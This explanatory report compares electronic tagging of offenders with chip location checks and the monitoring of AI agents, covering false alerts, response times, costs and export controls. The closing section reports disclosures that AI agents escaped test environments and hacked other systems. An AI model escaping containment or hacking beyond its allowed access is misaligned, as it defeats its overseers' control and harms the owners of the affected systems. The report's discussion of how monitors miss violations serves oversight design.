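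A simulation cannot show how smugglers would respond, but a cheap test can be worthwhile without catching all of them. Avellar and Grunewald propose running timing tests continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. They also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chips were secretly in another country would struggle to meet that deadline.

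### Chip location in US law

The US has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips there in 2024 and 2025. The true number is uncertain because investigators know only about the smuggling they have detected.

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers that contained Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he acknowledged that smugglers had taken the company's advanced chips to China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company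 based in Singapore (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Even if Nvidia follows the rules when it sells a chip, it may not know where the chip goes after passing through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller.

The Chip Security Act would require a way to check whether exported chips have gone to a prohibited destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement.

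The department could choose timing tests or accept periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could hide illicit chips before a predictable visit. Rehman has no legal training, but the Super Micro case supports the concern. In mid-November, Congress was still considering whether to include the act in its annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

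Chipmakers have resisted the proposal. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposal's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises a later account by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the act. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account.

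Nvidia's own products make the claim that locating chips is infeasible less convincing. Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a basic timing test for Nvidia's H100 chip, and that Nvidia has been developing optional software that estimates a chip's location from its response times. In December, Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026) reported that Nvidia would make tracking mandatory for certain foreign customers.

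Critics also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location features could give attackers a new way into the systems that chips power. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the act, replies that chips already report their temperature and power use, so adding location would require little technical change. It also complains that trade associations want proof that the technology works worldwide while opposing the deployment that could provide it. These replies address the demand for proof better than the security concern, because software that handles a chip's secret key and communicates with outside servers needs careful testing even if the data it sends is harmless.

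Tracking the location of chips would not stop a Chinese company from renting computing power in another country. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers some of these arrangements. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Officials cannot enforce such a rule by timing a chip's replies, because the chip replies just as fast whoever rents it. They need to know who the data centre's customers are and how much computing power each one uses.

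A chip's location also doesn't show whose AI is running on it. Bresnick (2026) notes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread.

### Where an AI agent is

Suppose a company in Manchester uses an AI agent to order parts from a supplier in Singapore. The program that manages the task runs on a rented server in Ireland and calls an AI model on chips in Virginia whenever it needs to decide what to do. The agent's location could mean where the chips are, where the program runs or where the agent's actions take effect.

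A timing test could confirm that the chips were in or near Virginia. That would help officials enforce export controls or work out which country's authorities could inspect the hardware. IAPS adds that locating chips could help regulators find large clusters that someone might be using to train AI models. None of these purposes requires knowing what any particular agent is doing.

Finding the program is harder. The company and its cloud provider should have records of which server it is on, but it could move to another country mid-task. Investigators might still want to know where it is, because the cloud provider may hold the logs they need and may be able to stop the program. A rule about where personal data can be processed would also depend on where the server is, and on the location of the chips in Virginia if the program sent personal data to the model.

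The two-piece tag had a cuff to show whether the wearer and the tracker were together. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is remote attestation, in which a computer proves to an outsider what software it is running. Combined with a timing test, attestation could link a program to a machine in a known area. If the program moved to another machine, the check would have to be repeated there.

The agent's actions take effect in Singapore, where the supplier receives the order. If the order is fraudulent, the agent's identifier and activity logs will be more useful to the supplier in finding out who is responsible than the location of a chip in Virginia. Requiring the agent to use chips in an approved country would not prevent the fraud, because the agent could send the same order from there.

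For a tagged person, these places are usually the same. A man banned from visiting his former partner has to go near her home to break the rule, so a GPS tag can provide good evidence. But if he is also banned from contacting her, he can break that rule by phoning from his living room, and the tag's location data won't show it. Most of what an AI agent does is more like the phone call, because the agent doesn't have to be near what it affects.

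A better equivalent of an exclusion zone for an agent would be a list of accounts, files or services that it may not use. A system could check each request against the list without knowing where the agent was running. Someone would still have to update the list when an account closed or the agent's task changed, as California's parole officers had to redraw the zones when a wearer moved.

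## False alarms and how many alerts are real

A drifting GPS tag and a wearer breaking curfew can set off the same alert. An alert without a breach is a false alarm, and counting false alarms requires finding out what the wearer was actually doing. Monitoring services often don't check, so their figures usually show the number of alerts but much less often how many were real.

### Following 1,000 alerts in England and Wales

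A review for the Ministry of Justice, cited by the National Audit Office, found that tags in England and Wales produce between 530,000 and 3 million alerts a year. About 28,700 people were recorded as tagged in March 2026, so that is roughly 18 to 105 alerts a year per wearer. The top of the range is almost six times the bottom, which suggests that the ministry has no firm count.

Staff review every alert and send officials a breach pack for 10% to 50% of them. Only 20% to 27% of these packs have a recorded outcome, and nearly half of the recorded outcomes are "no further action". The table applies these percentages to 1,000 alerts, with the low figures in one column and the high figures in the other.

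| Stage | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alerts caused by software errors | 30 | 100 |
| Breach packs sent to officials | 100 | 500 |
| Packs with a recorded outcome | 20 | 135 |
| Recorded outcomes in which officials took action | about 10 | about 70 |

The share of alerts that are real could be higher than 1% to 7%, because at least 73% of the packs have no recorded outcome, and a missing outcome doesn't mean the alert was false. A probation officer may have warned the wearer and never updated the record, or may not have opened the pack. If officials acted on the unrecorded packs as often as on the recorded ones, the last row would rise to between 50 and 270. That range is a guess, because officers may be more likely to record an outcome when they have done something.

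An alert marked "no further action" may still have been real. Someone who gets home 20 minutes late because of a cancelled train has broken his curfew, but an officer may reasonably let it go. Software errors are the only alerts in the table that the review attributes to a fault, and that category excludes flat batteries, lost signals and drift.

Serious and trivial alerts also look much alike when they reach officials. At one police force, the auditors saw cases where high-risk offenders had gone unmonitored for long periods and others where brief gaps had technical causes. The force often appeared to handle both in the same way.

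### Why alert counts differ so much

American figures show how much the number of alerts depends on what an agency counts. *Some ankle bracelet alarms go unchecked*, by the Associated Press reporters Caruso and Riccardi, reports that 21 US agencies logged 256,408 alarms from 26,343 people in April 2013, or nearly ten per person. The figures cover only agencies that answered the reporters' questions, and they don't separate real breaches from dead batteries.

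The same article describes a Tennessee audit of 68 people with GPS tags, who set off 11,347 alerts in ten months. Officers failed to clear or confirm 80% of them, so nobody knew whether roughly 9,000 alerts were real. They included thousands for leaving home without permission or entering prohibited places.

The Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism's *State GPS Monitoring Has Huge Problems* gives a far higher figure. In May 2017, Wisconsin's tags on roughly 1,500 people generated more than 260,000 alerts, about as many as all 21 agencies had logged.

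| Where and when | Alerts | People tagged | Alerts per person per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, one year | 530,000 to 3 million | about 28,700 | 1.5 to 9 |
| Cook County sheriff, Illinois, 2020–21 | over 167,000 | about 3,600 | 4 |
| 21 US agencies, April 2013 | 256,408 | 26,343 | 10 |
| Tennessee audit sample, ten months | 11,347 | 68 | 17 |
| Wisconsin, May 2017 | over 260,000 | about 1,500 | 170 |

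Wisconsin's system logged an alert whenever a tag lost touch with the network, so the state's alert rate, 17 times that of other places, probably doesn't mean that people there broke the rules 17 times as often. In that month, the system lost its mobile connection with 895 people a total of 56,853 times. Staff sorted through only 81,000 of the month's alerts by hand.

The rules for triggering alerts matter as much as the equipment. Los Angeles County had about 4,900 prohibited areas, roughly one per square mile, according to Prison Legal News' *GPS Monitoring System in Los Angeles Plagued by False Alerts, Ignored Alarms*. A probation officer there said that a ride on the Red Line train could set off ten alerts as the wearer passed schools. Those alerts would be based on correct positions, but the officer would learn from them only that the wearer had taken the train.

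An AI company could produce the same result by forbidding an agent to touch any file with "confidential" in its name, if half the files the agent needed had that label. Two companies could also report very different numbers of alerts from equally well-behaved agents if one logged every failed connection and the other logged only completed actions. A regulator that ranked companies by alerts per agent would reward the ones that logged less.

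### Attempts to measure false alerts

In an early case from Arizona, Armstrong and Freeman interviewed staff and examined two years of alerts from sex offenders on probation in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. A state law had made GPS tags compulsory for people convicted of dangerous crimes against children. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance puts the number of offenders in the study at 154.

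Lost satellite signals triggered a large share of the alerts, while real breaches of area and time limits were fairly rare. Real violations were more often tampering with the equipment, which also ended the tracking. Armstrong and Freeman warned that so many alerts without a violation could make officers complacent about the real ones, but they did not measure this effect. Their data cover one county and tags from the late 2000s, so the data are better evidence of how the problem arises than of how common it is now.

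In January 2021, a University of Chicago research lab told sheriff's staff in Cook County, which includes Chicago, that 80% of the alerts from their GPS supplier were false positives. The lab also said that 15% of wearers set off a false alert each day, which would be about 540 of the roughly 3,600 people tagged. The county's *Electronic Monitoring Review* (2022), prepared by consultants, repeats the 80% and 15% figures.

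The slides became public because a non-profit group, Transparency Chicago, obtained them through a freedom of information request. Chapman and Frazier report in *False Alarms* that the lab supplied the sheriff with software and analysis for the tagging programme, so it knew the data well but also had a reason to stress a problem that better software might solve. The 80% figure may also describe an unusually bad period. The sheriff had recently moved everyone from radio-frequency tags to GPS, and alerts in his records fell from 2,316 in June 2020 to 335 in February 2021.

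The county's review gives a lower estimate of false alerts than the lab's. Between April 2020 and April 2021, the supplier's system generated more than 167,000 alerts. Sheriff's staff recorded their response to only 11% of these, and 52.8% of those entries were false alarms or equipment malfunctions. Both estimates could be right, because the lab's covers everything the supplier sent, whereas the county's covers alerts that had reached the sheriff's staff, probably after call-centre workers had dismissed many of the obvious mistakes. If both are right, about half of the alerts were still false after people had screened them.

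Indiana went further with a 2022 law that required county agencies to report "false location alerts", in which a tag places the wearer somewhere he is not, through no fault of his own. The state's Justice Reinvestment Advisory Council published figures for 2024, the last full year. The average jurisdiction reported between 160 and 222 of these alerts per quarter for adults. In each quarter, at least 34 jurisdictions reported none, while one reported more than 6,000, and more than 9,000 in most quarters.

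Local settings explain some of that spread. A county that draws a tight boundary around a small flat will record more alerts from drift than one that draws a wide boundary around a farm, and a county that ignores absences of less than 30 minutes will record almost none. Some agencies were also still learning what to count. After contacting the agencies with extremely high or zero totals, the council reported "low confidence" in the statewide figures.

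One small county's figures are more useful because the council reports the count at each step. Over three months, 33 wearers produced 817,448 location readings. These led to 1,159 alerts, and staff confirmed that 139 of them, or 12%, were false location alerts. The other 88% were not necessarily breaches, because Indiana counted device malfunctions separately and its definition of a false location alert leaves out lost signals and flat batteries. Chicago's 80% and this county's 12% therefore measure different things, and neither is a general rate for tagging.

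A 2025 Indiana law removed the duty to report false location alerts, after a legislative committee had backed the bill 7–0, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services (2025). The Indiana Lawyer's *More than 14,000 Hoosiers on electronic monitoring, data shows* says the aim was to make things simpler for people in the field. The old numbers were poor, but now even a county with thousands of false alerts doesn't have to report them. The Justice Reinvestment Advisory Council's report for 2025 covers only device malfunctions, which numbered between 400 and 513 per quarter among adults.

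### When a false alarm leads to jail

Cody McCormick went to jail in Wisconsin because his GPS tag had bad mobile reception. He has to wear the tag because of a conviction for a sex offence, and he was living with his grandmother in a rural area where the tag kept losing contact with the monitoring centre. Police found him where he was supposed to be and took him to jail anyway. He stayed there for about three days and lost his job at his family's restaurant. He later went back to jail briefly for alleged tampering, although a police report said he had shown officers that the tag was intact. Officials gave him a new tag and did not charge him.

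There were other cases like his. The Wisconsin Center for Investigative Journalism compared the 52 arrest warrants that the monitoring centre issued in May 2017 with the centre's repair requests. In 13 cases, the wearer's equipment had been having technical problems at about the same time. Those warrants may still have been justified, since a person with a faulty tag can also break a curfew. But staff had narrowed more than 260,000 alerts down to 52 warrants, and a quarter of those still involved suspect equipment. In the same month, strap inspections showed that 14 alerts for tampering, which is a felony in Wisconsin, were false.

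A spokesman for the state's corrections department said, "There is no such thing as a 'false alert.'" State law requires continuous tracking, so if the monitoring centre can't resolve an alert, the department takes the wearer into custody. This is consistent, but it means a wearer can be detained because of failures in equipment that he didn't choose and can't repair. One county sheriff said he had refused to detain a man on a warrant that seemed to come from a faulty device. The department had earlier told Wisconsin Watch that it kept no statistics on how many alerts GPS wearers triggered or how often these led to jail.

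A case in Cook County shows how hard it can be to disprove an alert. Michael Matthews was awaiting trial for murder and living in his brother's basement when his tag began sending alerts that he was leaving the house. Deputies tested the tag there in July 2021 and decided that it worked. His brother installed a camera, and Matthews tried to stay in view, even sleeping in a recliner. In December a judge sent him back to jail over 15 alleged violations.

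WTTW News' *Designed to Reduce Cook County Jail Population, Electronic Monitoring System May Produce False Readings* reports that the camera had recorded him at home during seven of them. In one recording he was using his laptop at half past one in the morning, while the tag's data showed him moving quickly between houses across the neighbourhood. His lawyer said the judge refused to watch the videos. He spent more than three months in jail before prosecutors accepted that there was evidence that "directly contradicts" the allegations. His camera system deleted footage after 30 days, and he learned of some allegations too late to check them.

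Another of his alleged trips took him across the street, through a neighbour's garden and back within four minutes. A specialist in mapping data found that the signal quality had dropped from high to medium at the furthest point, which suggested that the recorded location had drifted. The tag's own data therefore gave reason to doubt the alert, but only to someone who knew how to read it.

Other false alarms in Cook County came from communication errors rather than satellite errors. The Bail Project, a charity that pays bail for people who cannot afford it, reported that communication errors caused about half of its clients' returns to jail. A court had approved the person's journey, but the sheriff's office said it had never received the paperwork. The tag recorded the person's location correctly, but the schedule of where he was allowed to be was wrong.

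Most false alarms don't lead to jail, but they can still be frightening. Charles Bobock told Chapman and Frazier that officers handcuffed him in his home five times in eight days. Nobody can say how typical this was. The call-centre contractor could not separate calls to people wearing the sheriff's monitors from calls to people elsewhere, so there was no count of how often the sheriff's wearers were contacted about alerts.

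False alarms also hurt the people tagging is meant to protect. Cook County's chief judge runs a separate GPS programme, largely for domestic violence cases, that can warn a victim on her phone when the accused comes near. Victims' advocates told the county's reviewers that some of these warnings were false and that others never came. Judges had seen so many glitches that they tended to give the accused the benefit of the doubt, and some of the accused exploited this by deliberately coming close. Because alerts were unreliable, people in the sheriff's programme were being locked up over doubtful ones, while people in the judge's programme were being excused for real ones.

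Wrongly stopping an AI agent can harm whoever depends on its work, but the agent itself doesn't lose a job or miss its children while someone investigates. Its operator could easily end up in Matthews's position, though. If a bank's software flagged an agent for fraud and the bank told the operator two months later, the operator might already have deleted the logs that would clear the agent. Quick notice and a minimum period for keeping logs would be cheap safeguards.

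### Why most alerts about rare events are false

In the small Indiana county, only 139 of 817,448 readings led to a false location alert, or about one in 5,900. Yet these false alerts made up 12% of all the county's alerts. The council presented such figures to show how rarely GPS goes wrong, and they describe the equipment fairly. But an officer who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is to be real.

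The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common real breaches are among everything monitored. Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI agents for 100 days, or a million agent-days. On 100 of those agent-days, an agent commits a violation, such as copying customer data to an outside server. The company's detector has a sensitivity of 99%, so it catches 99 of the 100 violations. Its false-positive rate is 1%, so it also raises 9,999 false alerts over the 999,900 agent-days without a violation.

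share of alerts that are real = 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

About 99% of this detector's alerts would be false, even though a company could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate. Innocent days outnumber guilty ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate on innocent days produces far more false alerts than there are real violations. The next table shows the effect of changing the false-positive rate or the number of violations, with sensitivity held at 99%.

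| Real violations per million agent-days | False-positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

To make half of its alerts real, the company would have to cut its false-positive rate to a hundredth of what it was. Raising the sensitivity from 99% to 100% would add one true alert and hardly change the share of alerts that are real.

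Curfew alerts from tagged offenders may be more likely to be real than alerts about the AI violations that worry regulators most. People come home late fairly often, so a curfew alert has a reasonable chance of being real. If serious violations by agents are much rarer, a detector as accurate as a GPS tag would produce an even higher share of false alarms. The share would be lower for minor, frequent violations, such as an agent exceeding a spending limit by a few pounds.

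A false-positive rate means little unless the developer says whether it applies to an action, a task or a day. An agent may take thousands of actions a day, and a detector that checks each one can raise a false alert on any of them. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions in a day has a 63% chance of triggering at least one false alert.

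Detecting whether a website visitor is an agent is a different problem, because agents may not be rare. Suppose half of a site's million visitors are automated. A detector with the same 99% sensitivity and 1% false-positive rate would correctly flag 495,000 of them and mistakenly flag 5,000 people, so 99% of its alerts would be real. The site might be happy with that, but it would have treated 5,000 human customers as machines. If only one visitor in a thousand were automated, the same detector would flag about ten people for every agent. Error rates measured on one company's traffic therefore don't show how far another company can trust the detector's alerts.

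### Whether software could sort the alerts

Tagging companies have long promised that better software would deal with false alarms. In Arizona Capitol Times' *'False positives' hamper GPS monitoring* (2007), a representative of the GPS company Omnilink said its system could reduce them by about 80%. That would greatly help a probation office, but in the example of the 10,000 agents it would still leave about 2,000 false alerts for 99 real ones. An investigator would have to open about 21 alerts to find one violation.

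Equipment has improved since then. Massachusetts replaced all 3,000 of its GPS tags in 2016 because of poor mobile coverage, and people with tags in Wisconsin generally said they had fewer malfunctions over time. Cook County gave some wearers a home beacon, which works much like the base unit of a curfew tag, but one man with two beacons said he still got false alarms and that officers had installed one of the beacons incorrectly.

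Supporters of monitoring AI agents have a better case than Omnilink had. Having a second AI system read an alert costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to send two deputies to a house. Matthews needed a camera to show what he was doing, but an agent's log can show the instruction it received, the file it opened, the address it sent the file to and whether the transfer succeeded. In many cases, this would be enough to establish what happened within seconds.

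A log is less likely to show whether the agent had permission. A manager may have approved the transfer by phone or in a system that the monitoring software can't access, much as Cook County's courts approved journeys that the sheriff's office didn't know about. The company would need to record approvals somewhere the software could check, because a more detailed log wouldn't solve this problem.

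Sorting can also discard real alerts. Suppose a second program reviews the 10,098 alerts from the earlier example. It keeps 95% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 94 real alerts and 500 false ones, so almost one in six is real, up from one in a hundred. People could plausibly read 594 alerts, but the two programs together would miss six violations instead of the one missed by the first program alone.

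The calculation also assumes that the programs make unrelated mistakes. If both misread the same unusual but harmless database command, the second will confirm the first one's error. Two copies of the same AI model are therefore poorly suited to checking each other. A check that uses different evidence, such as the receiving server's records, should remove more false alerts.

Simple filters have failed badly in tagging. Federal probation officers in Syracuse, New York, were tired of alarms from lost satellite signals, so they asked their monitoring company to contact them only about alerts that lasted more than five minutes. They then missed 46 alerts in nine weeks from David Renz, who was awaiting trial on child pornography charges. One alert came when he removed his tag. He then raped a ten-year-old girl and killed her mother.

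Orange County in Florida turned off all immediate notifications except those for attempts to remove the tag. According to Caruso and Riccardi, a man awaiting trial for a home invasion then broke his curfew 53 times in a month without any response. Prosecutors said he shot three people during one of those violations, killing a 19-year-old who was due to testify against him.

Both offices chose filters that made the workload manageable, without checking which alerts the filters removed. The Syracuse rule sorted alerts by how long they lasted, but cutting a strap takes seconds. A filter for AI agents could fail in a similar way if it ignored small data transfers, since a password is only a few characters long.

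An auditor could look for such mistakes by checking a random sample of the alerts that the software dismissed. This works well when the software is dismissing many real violations, but badly when they are rare among the dismissed alerts. If an auditor checked 3,000 dismissed alerts and found nothing wrong, the true rate of missed violations could still plausibly be as high as one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 missed violations in a million dismissed alerts.

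A company could test its alerts more directly by planting violations. For example, it could instruct a test agent to copy a dummy customer file to an outside server and check whether the alert reached a person. It could do this hundreds of times a day, whereas a tagging service would have to pay someone to wear a tag and walk out of a house. The results would show how often the system catches the kinds of violation the testers thought of, but it might do much worse on others. Monitored agents may also behave differently from test agents told to misbehave, so the company would still need to investigate some ordinary alerts thoroughly enough to find out whether they were real.

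## Who answers an alert, how fast and at what cost

When a wearer has actually broken a condition, the response in England and Wales can take days. Serco has a deadline for reporting the violation to officials, but the police have no deadline for acting on the report, and the probation service has very few.

### The contractor's deadline

Serco counts breaches in 24-hour periods that begin at 7am. If the man on bail leaves his house at 9pm on a Monday, during his curfew, the breach falls in the period that ends on Tuesday morning. Serco must then send an initial notification by 10am on Tuesday and the breach pack by noon on Wednesday. It can therefore send the pack up to 39 hours after he leaves and still meet its contract.

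The delay can range from 29 to 53 hours, depending on when in the period the breach happens. Serco is usually faster. The National Audit Office found that in February 2026 Serco was sending breach packs an average of 20 hours after the alert. But in most months between August 2024 and July 2025, Serco sent fewer than half of its breach notifications within the time limits that now apply.

Staff at one probation office told the auditors that the permitted times felt too long and that the packs were often lengthy and hard to interpret. The police complained that early notifications used to contain too little detail for them to arrest anyone, though this has improved. A quick message helps someone act that night to protect a frightened former partner, while a complete file gives a court evidence it can rely on.

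In its 2022 strategy, the Ministry of Justice promised a system that would let officials respond quickly to breaches, but neither the ministry nor the prison and probation service defined "quickly". Some people the auditors interviewed assumed that a breach would lead to immediate action.

Response times like these would be too slow to be of much use for AI agents. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about 1,600 more in the 39 hours before the details arrived. But an agent's log can supply the evidence with the alert, so there is less reason to make anyone wait for it.

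### What the police and probation do next

Police forces receive the information, assess it, decide what to do and update Serco. They have no target for how long this takes and no agreed way of deciding which cases come first. The ministry cannot simply impose one, because the police and courts are independent of it. The government's *Electronic monitoring court bail protocol* aims to maintain the confidence of the public and the courts in tagging, but it does not change existing processes.

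Nobody knows how many breaches lead to enforcement. The prison and probation service's regular internal reports do not show what share of breaches get a response, how long the response takes or what it leads to. Most breach packs have no recorded outcome.

Police officers also doubt that an arrest achieves much. They told the auditors that dealing with bail breaches takes a lot of work and that courts frequently send people home on the same conditions. The auditors could not check this, because the ministry and the courts service do not routinely analyse what courts decide in these cases. If the officers are right, hiring more of them would lead to more arrests but might not change what happens to the people arrested.

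Probation has a little more structure. Under national guidance, administrative staff should prompt a colleague if no outcome has been recorded five days after a breach. But the service was short of about 2,200 full-time staff in March 2026, and it expected still to be short of 1,500 in September, when a new early-release scheme was due to start sending it more tagged people. Between 2023 and 2025, 31% of target appointments with offenders did not take place because workloads were unmanageable. A service that misses planned appointments will also struggle to respond to breaches, and probation officials told the auditors that these responses were often late or missing.

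The Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates published an inspection of both services on 29 October 2026. One strand examined how the police handle the four steps for people on bail, and whether forces tell victims about breaches and bail hearings. The other examined tagging in community sentences and after release from prison. Besides the late fittings, the inspectors found communication problems and fragmented systems. EconoTimes reports that weaknesses found in a 2022 inspection had persisted.

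The inspectors made 30 recommendations, most due within 12 months, to the National Police Chiefs' Council's lead for tagging, the chief constables, the Ministry of Justice, and the prison and probation service. No one is in charge of the whole system, so each can fix only part of it. The chief constables can speed up their own forces' decisions, but they can't shorten Serco's deadline or change what a court does with the person they arrest.

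Sometimes the authorities act without tag data. Michelle, the woman whose former partner left prison without his promised GPS tag, told the *Guardian* that she had reported two breaches herself and that he went back to prison for 56 days each time. A tag would have spared her from having to watch for him, but the recalls depended on officials who believed her and had the power to act.

### Choosing which breaches to ignore

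In October 2026 the Metropolitan Police, the country's largest force, openly began limiting its response to tag alerts. *Police to reduce enforcement of minor tag breaches*, a Sky News report carried by Black Country Radio, describes a pilot that runs until the spring. Officers still review every notification, but they don't act when someone breaks a curfew or lets a battery go flat for less than an hour, unless the wearer poses a particular risk. They prioritise domestic abusers and other high-risk offenders.

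The force expects the pilot to cut breaches that need police action by more than 15%. Its commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, has said his officers deal with over 100 tag breaches a day, so the pilot might spare them 15 or 20. A sergeant in a unit that tracks wanted offenders said there were "not enough cops" to manage the early releases.

Like the five-minute rule in Syracuse, this one sorts breaches by how long they last. It is safer because an officer still looks at each case and can make an exception for risk. But that exception depends on a good risk assessment, and a man nobody has identified as dangerous can now leave home for 50 minutes every night without expecting a visit. Adding up each person's short absences over a week would catch him at little cost.

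Cook County, Illinois, moved in the opposite direction when its chief judge, Charles Beach, cut the threshold for a major violation from 48 hours of unapproved absence to three. *8% of people on electronic monitoring in Cook County are AWOL* (Baichwal, 2026) reports that the county counted 244 of the 3,048 people on the programme, or 8%, as missing in May. The rate was 4% before the new rules took effect on 28 January, but that figure used the 48-hour threshold, so the two percentages can't show whether more people were absconding.

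The judge's office released the figures after a shooting at a Chicago hospital on 25 April killed one police officer and wounded another. Prosecutors allege that the gunman was Alphonso Talley, who had four pending felony cases and had escaped from electronic monitoring that month. A shorter threshold gives officers a reason to look for someone like him sooner, but it also gives them more people to look for without adding officers.

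London's officers had more breaches than they could pursue, and Chicago's judge was being held responsible for people who had gone missing, so each changed the threshold to ease the more pressing complaint. An AI regulator will face both complaints. If it publishes the share of agents that are "out of contact", it should define the term first and keep reporting the old measure for a while after any change to the definition.

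### What tagging costs

The prison and probation service estimates that monitoring one person costs £4,900 a year, or a little over £13 a day. The direct cost for 2025–26 was about £133 million. That figure includes probation's costs but not those of the police and courts, which do much of the work when an alert turns out to be a real breach.

The main sums in the National Audit Office's accounts overlap, so they can't be added together:

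| Item | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost of the service | £133 million | 2025–26 |
| Serco's contract | £330 million | To 2030, or 2032 if extended |
| Allied's contract | £175 million | To 2030, or 2032 if extended |
| Additional payments agreed with Serco | up to £48 million | Life of the contract |
| Government fund for expanding tagging | up to £175 million | 2026–29 |
| Police chiefs' estimate of extra police work | about £20 million | Each year |

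Part of the additional money for Serco pays for spare capacity. Serco had planned to save money by sending one officer instead of two on more of its visits, which would have almost halved its field workforce. Delays to the new systems, some outside Serco's control, hindered this plan. Then the Sentencing Act 2026, which moves more offenders from prison into the community, made staff cuts look risky. The ministry agreed to pay up to £6 million of the £48 million so that Serco could keep staff for the expected surges.

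The expansion fund sets aside £22 million for closer probation supervision of the highest-risk people and £21 million for buying tags, but police forces told the auditors they had received nothing extra. The ministry expects the police to handle about 4,200 more bail breaches a year that end in custody, some of them unrelated to tags. The Victims' Commissioner cites police leaders who put the unfunded cost of the early-release scheme at almost £500 million. That estimate covers all the extra licence breaches and reoffending they expect, not just the tagging.

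A prison place cost about £54,000 on average in 2023–24, according to Ministry of Justice figures, or 11 times the £4,900 for a year of tagging. On those averages, tagging pays for itself if at least one wearer in 11 would otherwise have been in prison for the same length of time. The true proportion needed is higher, because the £4,900 omits police and court work, and because a prison with one empty cell still has to heat the wing and pay the officers. Recalls also reduce the saving. At the average rate, a 56-day recall costs about £8,300, more than a year and a half of tagging.

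Ordinary supervision is a better comparison for many wearers, since they would be on probation with or without a tag. The government has promised probation up to £700 million more by 2028–29, an increase of 45%, which implies a budget of about £1.6 billion in 2025–26. That is about £6,500 for each of the roughly 240,000 people on probation. This average is crude because the budget also pays for work such as advising courts on sentences. By this estimate, a year of tagging costs about three-quarters as much as a year of supervision. For someone leaving prison, the cost of the tag is usually added to the cost of supervision.

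### Charging the wearer

Taxpayers fund tagging in England and Wales, but in the US the wearer often pays. A 2014 survey by NPR, the public radio network, found that 49 of the 50 states had fees for electronic monitoring. Ava Kofman reported in ProPublica's *Digital Jail* (2019) that a private company in St Louis charged people awaiting trial $10 a day, or about $300 a month.

People who are charged for wearing a tag cannot choose a cheaper one or refuse it. A wearer who falls behind on payments may end up in trouble with the court for being poor, even if he has kept every curfew. A company that collects a daily fee also earns more the longer people stay on the tag, and if monitoring costs the court nothing, the court has little reason to ask whether everyone it sends to the company needs it. Defenders of fees can reply that a tag costs the wearer less than losing a job while in jail, and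 that taxpayers shouldn't have to cover everything.

### Who could answer an alert about an AI agent

Suppose a bank notices at three on a Saturday morning that an AI agent is trying to move money out of several customers' accounts. The bank can block the transfers, but the agent may be trying the same thing at other banks. The agent's identifier names its operator, a small travel firm whose office is closed until Monday.

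The operator is the natural first contact because it knows what the agent was supposed to do, holds the logs and can withdraw the agent's access. But it may have reasons to play the problem down, particularly if stopping the agent would interrupt paid work or admitting a fault would expose it to a claim. Most small firms also don't have staff on duty around the clock.

The bank could contact the model provider, the company whose AI model the agent uses. If the agent uses the provider's own service, the provider can see the agent's requests and suspend the account. A large provider is also more likely to have staff working overnight. But the provider may not know whether the customers had authorised the transfers. If the operator has downloaded a model and runs it on its own machines, the provider has no account to suspend.

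The European Commission has stronger powers, but they are not designed for emergencies. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers apply to the companies that supply models, so national authorities would normally deal with the travel firm. The Commission also has no desk staffed at night to take the bank's call.

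The Commission's first big cases give some idea of how fast it works. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked the companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could open that month. Seven weeks between those dates is not slow for a regulator building a case against a large company, but the agents would have finished hacking long before then.

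Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice that accompanies the Act sets a deadline of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the provider learns of its model's involvement. Serco's 53 hours is slightly over the first limit and well within the second. As with Serco, the deadlines cover only the report to the authorities, who have no deadline for acting on it.

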